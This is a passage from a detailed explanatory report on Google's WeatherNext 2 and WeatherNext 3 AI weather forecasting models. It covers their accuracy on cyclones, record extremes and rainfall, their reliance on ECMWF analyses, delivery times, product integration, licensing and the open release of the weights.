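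The track scores include only storms that appeared in at least ten members of every ensemble at five or more lead times, which excludes 12 storms. They also omit any member in which the tracker did not find the storm. Fewer ENS members contained the storms, but Chalumeau and colleagues could not tell whether the forecasts or the tracker caused this. They tested only storms that happened, so the results don't measure false alarms.

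### Accurate placement, weak peaks

Chalumeau and colleagues also drew a box around each storm's track and calculated the CRPS for seven quantities inside it, including wind and pressure. WeatherNext 2 scored better than GenCast and ENS, and its percentage lead over ENS was larger inside the boxes than over the whole globe.

To test the placement of strong winds separately from their strength, the researchers compared the locations of each model's strongest 10% of winds with the locations of the strongest 10% in HRES-fc0. Making all winds 20% too weak would not change a model's score. WeatherNext 2 did best at nearly all lead times, with GenCast second.

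For peak wind, the researchers averaged the strongest wind in the box across ensemble members and compared this average with the strongest wind in HRES-fc0. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, however, forecast winds that were too weak by similar amounts at short and medium lead times, while ENS stayed within 10%. The bias shrank later in the forecasts, perhaps only because many storms had died out by then.

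A model can have the best CRPS and still be biased on peak wind because CRPS averages the errors at every point, while the peak depends on a single point. Suppose there are ten points in a row, with a wind of 30 metres per second at one of them and 10 at the rest. One forecast puts the storm in the right place but too weak, and another has the right strength but puts it one point away:

| Forecast | Error at the storm's real position | Error where the forecast puts the storm | Average error over ten points | Error in peak wind |
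|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right place, 24 m/s | 6 | 6 (the same point) | 0.6 | −6 |
| Wrong place, 30 m/s | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

The weak forecast has a much lower average error, because the misplaced storm is wrong at two points. Chalumeau and colleagues found a similar contrast in an earlier set of 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. GenCast's CRPS around the storms was 3–5% better than that of NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 over most of the forecast, but its peak winds were further from the reference than FourCastNet 3's for about the first six days.

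The comparison of peak winds somewhat favours ENS, because ENS and HRES-fc0 come from the same ECMWF forecasting system. HRES-fc0 is also not a direct measurement of a storm's wind, and its peaks averaged only 19.5 metres per second (38 knots), although every storm reached at least 64 knots at some point. The average includes days when the storms were forming or fading, but a 28 km grid also smooths out the strongest winds. The separate cyclone forecasts are therefore a better source for the likely maximum wind at landfall than the highest value on a WeatherNext 2 map.

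### Too little spread around storms

Chalumeau and colleagues checked calibration by ranking the HRES-fc0 wind at each point among the 49 ensemble members. The wind can rank anywhere from below all the members to above all of them, which gives 50 possible ranks. In a calibrated ensemble, each rank should occur 2% of the time.

At medium lead times, the actual wind fell outside the range of WeatherNext 2's ensemble members too often, and more often above it than below, so the members were too similar and their winds somewhat too weak. The same was true of the strongest wind at each place over the whole forecast. GenCast had the same problem, while the ENS members were too spread out. At long lead times all three looked nearly calibrated, but by then most of the storms had faded.

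These errors are compatible with the nearly perfect global spread that Alet and colleagues reported, because tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the globe. If the real wind exceeds all 49 members more often than it should, anyone who estimates risk by counting members will underestimate the chance of the most damaging winds.

### Do wind and pressure still match?

In a real cyclone, stronger winds go with lower central pressure, but WeatherNext 2's training score does not enforce this link. Chalumeau and colleagues tested for the link in the model's forecasts by taking the strongest wind and the lowest pressure around the storm from each ensemble member at each time.

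The researchers correlated the ensemble members' ranks by wind speed and by pressure, rather than the values themselves, so that weak winds would not affect the result. A correlation of −1 would mean that the member with the strongest wind always had the lowest pressure, the second strongest had the second lowest, and so on. The correlation was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for HRES-fc0. WeatherNext 2, which was trained on separate scores, thus produced nearly the same relationship between wind and pressure as GenCast, which learns the joint distribution directly.

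This partly answers the *Nature* referee who doubted that the winds would stay in balance with the pressure field. But the test is loose, because the researchers pooled different storms and lead times. Mature storms have strong winds and low pressure, and fading storms have neither, so the pooled data would show some correlation even if wind and pressure varied independently among the members on any one day. Comparing the members of a single forecast at a single time would be a stricter test.

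### Why the peaks are too weak

The most likely cause is the training data. ERA5 understates the maximum winds of cyclones, and about 97% of the parameter updates in the 2025 paper's training schedule used it. Google then adjusted the model on HRES-fc0, which has stronger storms. But Chalumeau and colleagues found that storms in WeatherNext 2's forecasts still had winds and pressures closer to those in ERA5. They treat this as a sign that ERA5 still influences the model, though the resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 is the cause.

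Training on long rollouts could also weaken storms. Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, tested this on a model close to AIFS Single, ECMWF's single-forecast AI model. They trained three versions and compared them on storms from 2022 to 2024:

| Training | Track | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 only | About level with ECMWF's physics-based model | Much too weak from 12 hours onwards |
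| ERA5, then operational analyses in single steps | Better than the physics-based model | About level with it, and better beyond 36 hours |
| ERA5, then operational analyses in rollouts of up to 72 hours | Better than the physics-based model | Much too weak |

For Cyclone Mocha in May 2023, the version trained without rollouts predicted a central pressure of 946 hPa four days ahead, close to the observed 944. The version trained with rollouts predicted 971 hPa, a far weaker storm. Rollout training includes later days in the score, when small features are hardest to predict, so it pushes a single-forecast model more strongly towards blurring them.

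The incentive should be weaker for WeatherNext 2, which trains on rollouts of at most two days and whose score rewards distinct scenarios. Two of Chalumeau and colleagues' results also suggest that rollouts are not the main cause. GenCast, which learns to predict one step at a time, has a similar bias in peak wind. And WeatherNext 2's maps contain more small-scale variation than HRES-fc0, whereas a smoothed forecast would contain less. (Some of that extra variation may be artefacts like the honeycomb pattern.)

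Google could fairly easily test this directly. Alet and colleagues have already trained a reduced version of the model with and without rollouts, but they compared the general accuracy and storm tracks of the two, not their peak winds.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Weak storm winds are part of a wider argument about whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi with the physics-based HRES on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models did worse than HRES. They underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record.

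All three AI models give a single forecast, which tends towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature tomorrow is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The average is 40. If researchers score only the days on which the record was broken, a forecast of 40 will be 2 degrees too low every time, even though it is the correct average. The shortfall is larger for more extreme records, so a growing error does not by itself show that a model cannot extrapolate.

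Zhongwei Zhang, who led the earlier study, also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on records in 2022. It found that the models' ranking depends on the score. HRES tended to do best on scores that counted only cases where a record occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and HRES by predicting records that did not happen.

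Both kinds of score are biased. The first ignores false alarms, and one of the others penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, which favours cautious models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) avoids some of this bias by recalibrating every model's forecasts before scoring them. After recalibration, GraphCast and FuXi gave more useful information about extremes than HRES in most settings.

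None of these studies tested WeatherNext 2, which gives a range of outcomes and can include a record even when its average does not. Wessel and colleagues found it better than ENS on record heat, as described above. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to cold and wind. It used the weather over land in 2022, on a coarse grid with points about 170 km apart, and took its records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021.

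The researchers scored the forecasts with a version of CRPS that measures error only beyond the old record. If the record high is 40 degrees, any forecast or actual temperature below that counts as 40. Missed records and false alarms both raise the score. The researchers then moved the threshold further beyond the record, in units of the typical year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. If July's highest temperature typically varies by 1.5 degrees, a threshold two units beyond a record of 40 is 43 degrees.

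| Type of record and lead time | WeatherNext 2 against ENS at the old record | Two units beyond the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 20.8% better | 60.9% better |
| Cold, 2 days | 33.7% better | 41.5% better |
| Wind, 2 days | 15.7% better | Better |
| Wind, 10 days | Better | 4.8% worse |

About 99% of WeatherNext 2's 20.8% improvement for heat records came from cases where no record occurred and the model gave one a lower probability. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is different from predicting records that do happen, so the overall figure makes the heat results look stronger than they are. When heat records did fall, WeatherNext 2's error over the full range of temperatures was 3.1% larger than that of ENS.

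At the furthest threshold, ENS predicted record heat about eight times as often as it occurred, which made it easy to outperform. WeatherNext 2 predicted it only about two-thirds as often as it occurred. Record heat at this threshold occurred in only 28 cases, counting each grid point and time separately, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The results for cold are more convincing because, at the furthest threshold, WeatherNext 2 made smaller errors than ENS when record cold occurred.

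WeatherNext 2 performed worst on wind. Ten days ahead, it predicted winds beyond the furthest threshold about five times as often as ERA5 recorded them. The study that found its storm winds too weak used a different reference, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Around cyclones, its winds were stronger than those in ERA5 and weaker than those in HRES-fc0. If the same is true over land, its winds will look too strong against ERA5 and too weak against HRES-fc0. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to HRES-fc0, which contained almost twice as many record winds as ERA5, WeatherNext 2 generally did better than ENS.

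The conclusion that physics-based models are better at forecasting record-breaking weather therefore does not hold for WeatherNext 2 for heat and cold, at least in 2022. For wind, whether it holds depends on the lead time, the size of the record and the reference data.

These tests do not show that the model can predict weather unlike anything in its training data. A record in one place may be ordinary elsewhere, and the network applies the same parameters everywhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this more directly with FourCastNet, an earlier single-forecast model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). When they removed all storms of Category 3 or above from its training data, it could no longer forecast Category 5 storms accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, it kept some skill there, so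 it had learned from storms elsewhere.

No one has reported the same experiment on WeatherNext 2. The model can produce many scenarios, but they all come from networks trained on the same past weather, so the concern remains. A forecast of a Category 5 hurricane would not settle the question either, because the model's training data include earlier storms of that strength.

### Rainfall

Alet and colleagues left rainfall out of their main figures because they doubted the reference data. They scored the model's rainfall forecasts against ERA5, which also supplied the rainfall data for training, so a good score shows only that the model reproduces ERA5's rainfall, including any errors.

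The appendix to the WeatherNext 2 paper compares the model with GenCast on 12-hour and 24-hour rainfall totals. WeatherNext 2 did better on CRPS, on the error of the ensemble average and on SEEPS, a score that sorts each forecast into dry, light rain or heavy rain. SEEPS needs a single forecast, so the researchers used the average of the ensemble members. Averaging suits rainfall badly because if half the members predict no rain and half predict 10 mm, the average is 5 mm, which no member predicted.

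Rasp and colleagues later compared the model's rainfall forecasts for 2024 with satellite estimates, US radar and rain gauges. Against the satellite estimates, WeatherNext 2 and ENS were overconfident about whether at least 1 mm would fall in six hours. WeatherNext 3, whose training data included satellite-based rainfall estimates, had up to 60% less error than the two older models against the satellite data at short lead times, but only up to 10% less against gauges. In their six-week live comparison in 2026, AIFS ENS also predicted rainfall at gauges better than WeatherNext 2, although the rainfall scores were noisy.

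*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow et al., 2026) compares rainfall forecasts from FGN, GenCast and GraphCast with those from ENS in Africa, where gauges are sparse and ERA5's rainfall has known biases. The comparison uses three datasets that combine satellite and gauge measurements. FGN's error was typically about 5% smaller than ENS's. That figure covers only the places where the difference was statistically significant, so it probably overstates the typical gain across the continent.

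The gains varied by region and season. From June to September, one-day forecasts improved by more than 15% around Cameroon and Gabon, but the improvement fell to 2–5% at longer lead times. In the Congo Basin, the improvement stayed at 3–5%. The AI models did best in wet regions and lost their advantage on high ground, where ECMWF's finer grid better represents how mountains affect rain.

Nath and colleagues recalibrated every model before scoring it. They averaged each ensemble and used earlier forecasts to estimate how much rain follows an average of that size. For example, if 30% of earlier 5 mm forecasts were followed by no rain, a new 5 mm forecast would be given a 30% chance of no rain. This corrects the overconfidence that Rasp and colleagues found, so the 5% gain is relevant to weather services that recalibrate their forecasts, not to people who use the raw probabilities. After recalibration,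 GraphCast, which produces a single forecast, did about as well as FGN overall, though FGN was better at longer lead times.

Forecasts of heavy rain remain largely untested. Rasp and colleagues used no threshold above 4 mm in six hours because larger amounts were too rare to score reliably. Their test therefore does not distinguish 5 mm of rain from 100 mm.

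## Dependence on starting conditions, and what WeatherNext 3 changed

Each WeatherNext 2 run starts from ECMWF's analysis, HRES-fc0, and uses no observations directly. As a result, the forecasts are hours old when they arrive, errors in the analysis carry over into them, and all 64 ensemble members share one starting point. Its successor, WeatherNext 3, also takes in satellite images and starts a new forecast every hour, but it still needs the analysis.

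### What ECMWF supplies

Four-dimensional variational assimilation adjusts a short forecast, which Bonavita and Lean (2021), in *4D-Var for numerical weather prediction*, call the "background", to fit several hours of observations. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for its physics-based system, gives the quantity that the computer makes as small as possible:

$$J(\delta x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta x^{T}B^{-1}\delta x+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\bigl(H_i\,\delta x(t_i)-d_i\bigr)^{T}R_i^{-1}\bigl(H_i\,\delta x(t_i)-d_i\bigr)$$

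- δx is the correction to the background at the start of the period, and δx(tᵢ) is the same correction carried forward to time slot i.
- B describes the typical errors of the background, including how an error in one place or variable tends to go with errors in others.
- dᵢ is the difference between the observations in slot i and the values the background predicted for them.
- Hᵢ converts the correction into the change that the instruments would have measured.
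- Rᵢ describes the typical errors of the observations.

The first part of J grows as the correction gets larger, and the second grows as the result moves away from the observations. For the earlier example of a 10-degree forecast (typical error 1) and a 12-degree thermometer reading (typical error 2), J is δ²/2 + (δ − 2)²/8. This equals 0.5 with no correction and 2 with a 2-degree correction, which would match the thermometer. Its lowest value is 0.4, at a correction of 0.4 degrees.

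The physics-based model produces the background for this calculation, and a simplified version of the model carries the correction forward through 15-minute slots. A satellite measurement at 02:00 can therefore change the estimated wind at 22:00 the evening before. The computer compares the observations with a full-resolution forecast, searches for the best correction on coarser grids, and runs this cycle four times.

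Isaksen (2013), of ECMWF, reported that data assimilation used as much computing power as the centre's ten-day forecast. WeatherNext 2 replaces the forecast but not the assimilation.

ECMWF also has to choose between speed and completeness. *Continuous Data Assimilation for the IFS* (Lean, Bormann and colleagues, 2023) explains that the centre starts its forecasts from an early analysis of six hours of observations, with a tight deadline for receiving them. Observations that miss the deadline go into a later 12-hour analysis, which supplies a better background for the next cycle. Late data therefore reach WeatherNext 2 only indirectly, through ECMWF's next physics-based background forecast.

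### How old the forecast is when it arrives

ECMWF published its current delivery schedule in May 2026, and Google lists target times for its own forecasts, which typically vary by about 15 minutes. Together they give this timeline for a midnight run:

| Time (UTC) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21:00–03:00 | Instruments make the observations that go into the midnight analysis |
| 05:40 | ECMWF delivers the analysis |
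| 06:50 | The WeatherNext 2 forecast reaches Google Cloud Storage |
| 07:30 | The forecast reaches BigQuery and Earth Engine |
| 12:50 | The next run reaches Cloud Storage |

When the forecast arrives at 06:50, its first step, for 06:00, has already passed, so the first usable step is the one for noon. The newest observation behind the forecast is almost four hours old by then, and almost ten hours old when the next forecast arrives.

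The wait for the analysis cancels out most of the model's speed advantage. ECMWF delivers the first three days of ENS by 06:52 and the last day by 07:40. WeatherNext 2 therefore arrives at about the same time as ENS for a three-day forecast and 50 minutes earlier for a 15-day one. Its advantage is clearer at 06:00 and 18:00, when its runs cover 15 days and those of ENS cover six. A faster network could save at most part of the 70 minutes between the analysis and the finished forecast.

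### Errors in the analysis

Rasp and colleagues note that analyses have known biases, particularly in rainfall and surface temperature. WeatherNext 2 can learn such a bias during training and then start every forecast from an analysis that contains it. If the analysis is 1 degree too warm in a mountain valley on winter nights, the forecasts will tend to be too warm there.

Some errors arise when assimilation rejects correct observations. ECMWF's system rejects observations that differ too much from the background, which protects it from faulty instruments. But ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* warns that this can be counterproductive, for example when the system rejects buoy data near a hurricane. If the storm in the background is too weak and the system rejects a buoy's correct report of strong winds, WeatherNext 2 will also start with a storm that is too weak.

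Even an improvement to the analysis can make forecasts worse, because a network that has learned to compensate for old errors may keep compensating after they are gone. In May 2026, ECMWF added many more surface temperature observations and reduced a warm bias in Southern Ocean sea temperatures. Google had to retrain on the new data, and for WeatherNext 3 it used nearly four months of test output that ECMWF had produced before the switch.

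### One starting state for every member

ECMWF estimates the uncertainty of its analysis by making several versions of it. Training slides from ECMWF (2013) describe ten independent assimilation cycles, each with randomly altered observations and sea temperatures. ECMWF combined the differences between them with disturbances chosen to grow quickly over the first 48 hours, and used the results to start the members of ENS. The cycles now also vary the forecast model, soil moisture and sea ice, according to ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)*.

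These differences indicate where the analysis is doubtful. Over a well-observed continent, the versions should nearly agree. Over a remote ocean, they may place a young storm at points 100 km apart, and ENS members will start from a range of positions. WeatherNext 2 starts all its members from one position. Its network receives only the finished map, which doesn't show whether observations were scarce that day.

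ECMWF's AI ensemble starts 50 of its 51 members from the perturbed states made for ENS. WeatherNext 2's ready-made forecasts all start from HRES-fc0, but customers who run the model on Google's cloud service can supply their own starting data, so they could try perturbed states too.

### What WeatherNext 3 takes in

WeatherNext 3 receives two analyses, six hours apart, and the 12 most recent hourly images from a set of geostationary satellites, each of which stays above a fixed point on the equator. Google combines the images into one map of the globe in 11 bands of visible and infrared light. The images contain information about clouds, temperature and water vapour, and the newest is about an hour old. The network also predicts future images, which it can use as input for later steps.

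For example, when Google prepares a run at 14:00, the newest image is from 13:00, but the newest available analysis is from 06:00. Google takes ECMWF's two-hour forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00, and combines it with the images from 08:00 to 13:00. The result counts as the 08:00 run. An hourly run therefore often starts from a physics-based forecast as well as an analysis.

The new model has separate encoders and decoders for a 0.25-degree grid and a 0.1-degree grid, all connected to the same internal mesh. It still moves forward in six-hour steps, but it predicts the hours within each step in the same pass, without the separate network WeatherNext 2 used for hourly output. It also predicts cloud cover and solar radiation, which WeatherNext 2 did not.

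Google describes the result as a weather picture "roughly five times sharper" than before. That figure applies to near-ground temperature and humidity, which Google publishes on a 5 km grid. Other surface quantities are on a 10 km grid, and the upper atmosphere is still on a 25 km grid.

The extra detail is expensive. One WeatherNext 3 member takes 6.3 minutes on four chips, or about 25 times as much chip time as a WeatherNext 2 member. The main runs also arrive later after their nominal start, although the satellite images make their information more recent:

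| | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3, main runs | WeatherNext 3, runs in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts per day | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Forecast length | 15 days | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Delay from nominal start to Cloud Storage | 6 h 50 min | 7 h 45 min | 7 h 10 min |
| Age of newest observation on arrival | 3 h 50 min | 2 h 45 min | 2 h 10 min |

According to Google's specifications, the runs in between include only surface quantities. Hourly updates are therefore useful for forecasting the next two days but do not refresh the forecast for next week.

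Rasp and colleagues compared hourly starts with six-hourly starts of the same model. For rainfall, hourly starts gained two to three hours of lead time. This is about what one would expect, because the hourly version's advantage grows from zero just after a main run arrives to five hours just before the next. The benefit was largest at short lead times, when a thunderstorm can form between main runs.

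### Learning from weather stations

WeatherNext 3 also learns from temperature and humidity measurements from about 5,000 airport weather stations and thousands of others, mostly in Europe and North America, as well as from ships and buoys. Stations are rarely located at a grid point, so the network interpolates its internal values to each station's location and combines them with the station's height, whether it is on land or sea, and the time. It can then predict temperature and humidity for any place where the ground height is known.

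To test this, Rasp and colleagues kept a random 5% of the land stations out of training. At the airport stations among them, the new model's CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's at short lead times. It did only a few percent better at stations it had trained on, so it had learned relationships that also apply in new places.

The comparison understates how well the older models perform in everyday use. Rasp and colleagues adjusted the temperatures from WeatherNext 2 and ENS for the height of each station, but weather services usually also correct forecasts using past errors. That correction narrowed the gap considerably in the heat test by Wessel and colleagues. WeatherNext 3 makes a separate correction less necessary, but a user who already has one can expect a gain of less than 30%.

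The test also provides little evidence of accuracy in places with no stations nearby. The hidden stations were selected at random, so they have the same gaps as the full set, and few will be in remote areas. During development, the model's predictions were strongly biased in parts of the Andes, the Himalayas and the high-latitude oceans. Rasp and colleagues fixed much of this by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour at random locations, with values taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data. The station forecasts therefore still depend on physics-based estimates where real stations are scarce. Google says that local detail is especially important for Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, but the evidence that this detail is accurate is weakest in the parts of those regions with the fewest stations.

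### Other gains and remaining flaws

In the upper atmosphere, WeatherNext 3 was about 5% better than WeatherNext 2 overall, with a larger advantage for humidity at middle and high levels. Rasp and colleagues take the humidity result as a hint that the satellite images are valuable. But they also enlarged the network and extended its training data back to 1959, and they don't report results for a version without the images, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. WeatherNext 2 was still better for some quantities six hours ahead, but this matters little because that forecast arrives after the time it describes.

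The rainfall gains came from better training data. Google trained the model on NASA's satellite-based rainfall estimates and on Google's own estimates, which come from a separate network trained on data from an orbiting radar. Training on Google's estimates produced forecasts with up to 30% less error than those of earlier models, measured against US ground radar. Google's estimates also depend partly on physics-based modelling, because the network that makes them uses ERA5 and ECMWF's operational data alongside satellite measurements.

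WeatherNext 3 does not perturb its starting state either, and it uses two separately trained networks instead of four. To compensate for having fewer networks, it switches off a random part of the network at each step, and the part differs for each ensemble member. During training, both members have the same part switched off, so varying it between members when forecasting adds spread that the network was not trained to account for. Rasp and colleagues found this important for keeping the ensemble wide enough, but the forecasts of cyclone strength and size were still generally more overconfident than WeatherNext 2's.

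Some flaws are easier to see than before. The honeycomb patterns are worst in the new rainfall and station forecasts. Station temperatures in a single ensemble member can also jump every six hours, when the software draws new random numbers and the whole globe becomes slightly warmer or cooler. Probabilities and medians from all 64 members mostly avoid these problems, so they are better for hour-by-hour planning than any one member.

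### Public observations and public models

Google could not start WeatherNext 3 in its present form without ECMWF's analysis. The satellites also belong to public agencies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Google wrote in its announcement that the model works by "bypassing traditional modeling constraints", which is true of some of its training targets but not of its starting data.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, cites this dependence when arguing for public funding. A speaker in WMO's *AI in Disaster Resilience* argued that AI is "only as strong as the observations, data and scientific infrastructure" behind it. The speaker also welcomed the fact that AI forecasts need little computing power, which could let many more countries produce their own. In a call on AI issued in October 2025, the WMO congress said that AI must complement existing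 forecasting methods and infrastructure, not replace them.

The WMO represents the weather services that would lose most from being replaced, but its point about observations is hard to dispute, because no model can account for a storm that nothing has measured. AI may not always need physics-based models, but the case for keeping them is strong for now, because they produce both the analyses that Google's forecasts start from and most of the data used to train its AI models.

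Rasp and colleagues describe two ways that research groups are trying to forecast without physics-based analyses. In systems such as Aardvark Weather and Huracan, a network turns observations into an analysis, replacing the assimilation step in the daily forecast. But the network is trained on past analyses, which have come from physics-based systems. AIFS-DOP, from ECMWF, avoids this by predicting future observations directly from past ones. If that approach matches the best forecasts, it will show that a weather model can work without a physics-based analysis in either training or daily use.

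It has not reached that point. Rasp and colleagues call the results promising, but say most global systems of this kind are not yet operational or have coarser grids than physics-based models. Networks that forecast from observations over a single region are further along, especially for rain in the next few hours, but they lack data on weather approaching from far away, so they cannot forecast many days ahead.

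A model that learned only from observations would depend on them even more than WeatherNext 2 does, because no physics-based forecast would fill the large gaps in them. Health Policy Watch's *WMO Calls for Countries to Ramp Up Early Warning Systems* reports that, of 62 countries the WMO assessed in 2025, only half had the basic capacity to monitor extreme weather. The number of reports that land stations share with the WMO has risen by 60% since 2019, which should help both AI and physics-based forecasts.

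## Who can use the model and its forecasts

Anyone who has checked the weather in Google Search since an upgrade in November 2025 has seen forecasts that draw on WeatherNext 2. Google also provides the model's own forecast data on request, and since August 2026 anyone has been able to download the model and run it, even for commercial use.

### Forecasts in Google's products

In November 2025, Google upgraded the forecasts in Search, Gemini, Pixel Weather and the Google Maps Platform Weather API, which supplies forecasts to other companies' apps and websites. It planned to upgrade the forecasts in Google Maps within weeks. 9to5Google's *WeatherNext 2 is Google’s most accurate forecasting model* reports that WeatherNext became part of the core system behind all of Google's weather features.

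Google's internal system combines AI models, physics-based models and weather station observations, according to its Weather API documentation, so the temperature on a phone is not a direct reading from WeatherNext 2. The AI models include MetNet, another Google model, which Google Maps Platform's *Hyperlocal weather just got smarter* credits with powering the API. Forecasts on Google Home devices also combine WeatherNext 2 with MetNet and other models, according to Creative Collaboration's *Here’s how Google Home gets the data for its weather forecast* (2026). Google does not disclose how much weight each source gets.

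The API's forecasts must depend partly on other sources, because the API refreshes its hourly forecasts every 30 minutes, while WeatherNext 2 starts a new run only every six hours. The API also gives a chance of rain for each hour. WeatherNext 2 gives rain as six-hour totals, so another part of Google's system has to estimate when the rain will fall within each six-hour period.

It is hard to judge how much the upgrade to WeatherNext 2 improved the forecasts people see in Google's products. The November announcement includes no comparison of the products before and after the upgrade, and the 99.9% figure applies only to the model's own output. Google did compare its product forecasts with those of government agencies, and it reports that its errors in temperature and wind speed were the lowest or among the lowest in nearly every category. But that comparison ended in July 2025, before WeatherNext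 2 went into operation.

On 3 September 2026, Google began using WeatherNext 3 in Search, Gemini, Maps and the Weather API. It did not say whether WeatherNext 2 still contributes to those forecasts.

### The forecast archive

Google offers WeatherNext 2 forecasts through three of its cloud services. BigQuery is a database, convenient for looking up all 64 forecasts for one town. Earth Engine is a tool for analysing maps, and Cloud Storage holds the raw files for bulk download. A smaller dataset contains only the average of the 64 forecasts. Users must first fill in a request form.

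The archive begins in January 2022, more than three years before the model went into operation, so Google must have produced the earlier forecasts retrospectively. A wind farm operator could compare several years of these forecasts with the farm's output and learn to correct the model's usual errors.

Anyone using the archive to test accuracy should first find out which networks produced the older forecasts. The operational networks that Google later released had trained on data through 2024, and Google's catalogue entry for the archive does not give a training cut-off. If the same networks produced the forecasts for 2022 to 2024, they had trained on the weather they were predicting, and their scores would overstate their accuracy.

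The licence for each forecast depends on the time it describes, not on when Google issued it. Under Google's current licensing summary, data comes under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence (CC BY 4.0) once an hour has passed since that time. This licence allows commercial use as long as users credit the source. A forecast issued on Monday for noon on Friday would come under it at 13:00 on Friday. Some of Google's older pages give the delay as 48 hours.

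Stricter terms apply to forecasts of future weather, which are the ones most users want. Google's *GDM Real-Time Weather Forecasting Experimental Data Terms of Use* (2025) permits any internal use, so an energy company could use the forecasts to plan its trading. The company could also publish an estimate of national wind power based on them, because this would be a new product and nobody could easily recover the original data from it. It could not publish a temperature map that it had only recoloured or cropped to one country, because Google counts such a map as unmodified data. If customers can easily recover the original forecasts from a product, the company may supply it only to known customers for their own internal use.

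The terms prohibit use of the live data by residents of Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, and several countries and territories under sanctions. Companies elsewhere may not offer services based on it in those places either. Typhoons regularly hit Japan, so the restriction excludes some people who could benefit from the forecasts. Google gives no specific reason for including Japan, South Korea and Indonesia.

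The data are free, but Google may introduce a fee with a month's notice or withdraw the service, so a business that depends on the data would need a backup. Google also limits its total liability to $500. Users who publish findings must include a notice that the data are "not intended, validated, or approved for real world use". This is a legal disclaimer, not a finding about accuracy, and Google itself promoted the same forecasts in November 2025 as a basis for business decisions.

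Google still provides WeatherNext 2 data for existing users and recommends WeatherNext 3 for new projects.

### Custom forecasts on Google Cloud

In November 2025, Google announced an early-access programme that let customers run the model on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI. Google now calls the platform Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and customers still need approval to run WeatherNext 2 there. They can choose the forecast length, the number of ensemble members, and whether to use one or all of the model's four networks.

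Google suggests GFS, the US weather service's global forecasting system, as one source for customers who supply their own starting data. Using GFS would show how much a forecast depends on ECMWF's analysis, but the forecast could be less accurate because the networks were trained on ECMWF's data and may not handle the different errors in GFS as well.

Each ensemble member needs its own graphics chip (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory, either an NVIDIA A100 or an H100, so a full ensemble of 64 members needs 64 GPUs. New projects have a GPU allowance of zero, so customers have to request more. Google warns that if the allowance is too small, some members may fail, leaving an incomplete ensemble.

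In a standard job, setting up the machines takes several minutes, while a forecast takes about a minute on Google's own chips. Customers can avoid most of the setup time by reserving a group of machines, which also guarantees capacity during busy periods.

Customers may not use the model or its forecasts to develop a similar or competing product. This seriously restricts commercial forecasting companies, which might want to build one. They can avoid the restriction by running the openly released model on their own machines.

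### The open release

On 6 August 2026, Google released the code and weights for WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext Cyclones and WeatherNext 2-mini. The code has an Apache 2.0 licence, and the weights have a CC BY 4.0 licence. Both licences allow people to use, change and redistribute them commercially, provided they keep the required notices and give credit. Google DeepMind says the permitted uses include operational forecasting.

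Google's original terms for GraphCast were stricter. wirc-sjsu's *ai-models-graphcast*, a tool for running GraphCast, lists the model's weights under a licence that forbids commercial use. Google now lists the weights of GraphCast and GenCast under CC BY 4.0 as well.

According to Hugging Face, the release includes versions of WeatherNext Cyclones trained on data through 2022, through 2023 and through 2024, so researchers can repeat the tests on 2023 and 2024 storms with versions that were not trained on those storms.

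Google recommended WeatherNext 2 for all new projects when it released the weights, but now recommends it for research and for people who run models on their own machines. WeatherNext 3 is not on Google's list of open models, so WeatherNext 2 is still the newest model in the family that outsiders can download.

The full models need much more powerful hardware than the mini version:

| | WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones | WeatherNext 2-mini |
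|---|---|---|
| Grid spacing | 0.25 degrees (about 28 km) | 1 degree (about 111 km) |
| Points on each map | 1,038,240 | 65,160 |
| Separately trained networks | 4 | 1 |
| Parameters per network | About 184 million | About 57 million |
| Suitable hardware | About 50 GB of memory per member | A small GPU, such as NVIDIA's older P100 |
| Time for one 15-day forecast | About 1 minute on a TPU v5p | 20–25 seconds on a TPU v4 |

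WeatherNext 2-mini is the easiest version to try because it runs on a single TPU in a free notebook on Colab, Google's browser-based programming service. A developer, kashif, adapted it for Hugging Face's Transformers software and, in *WeatherNext 2 Mini*, reports a test on one six-hour forecast from October 2024. The error in surface temperature was 0.8 degrees, compared with 2.6 degrees for a forecast that assumed no change. The no-change forecast is easy to beat because six hours can separate afternoon from night, and kashif presents the result only as a check that the software works.

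The mini version is useful for teaching, testing software and exploring large weather patterns. It is much less useful for local forecasts, because a coastal town and the hills behind it may fall between the same grid points. Alet and colleagues found that the mini version's cyclone ensembles were too spread out at short lead times, which made its probabilities of rapid intensification less reliable. Because the mini version has only one network, its ensemble also cannot show how much the forecast depends on chance differences in training.

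### What a small weather service would have to supply

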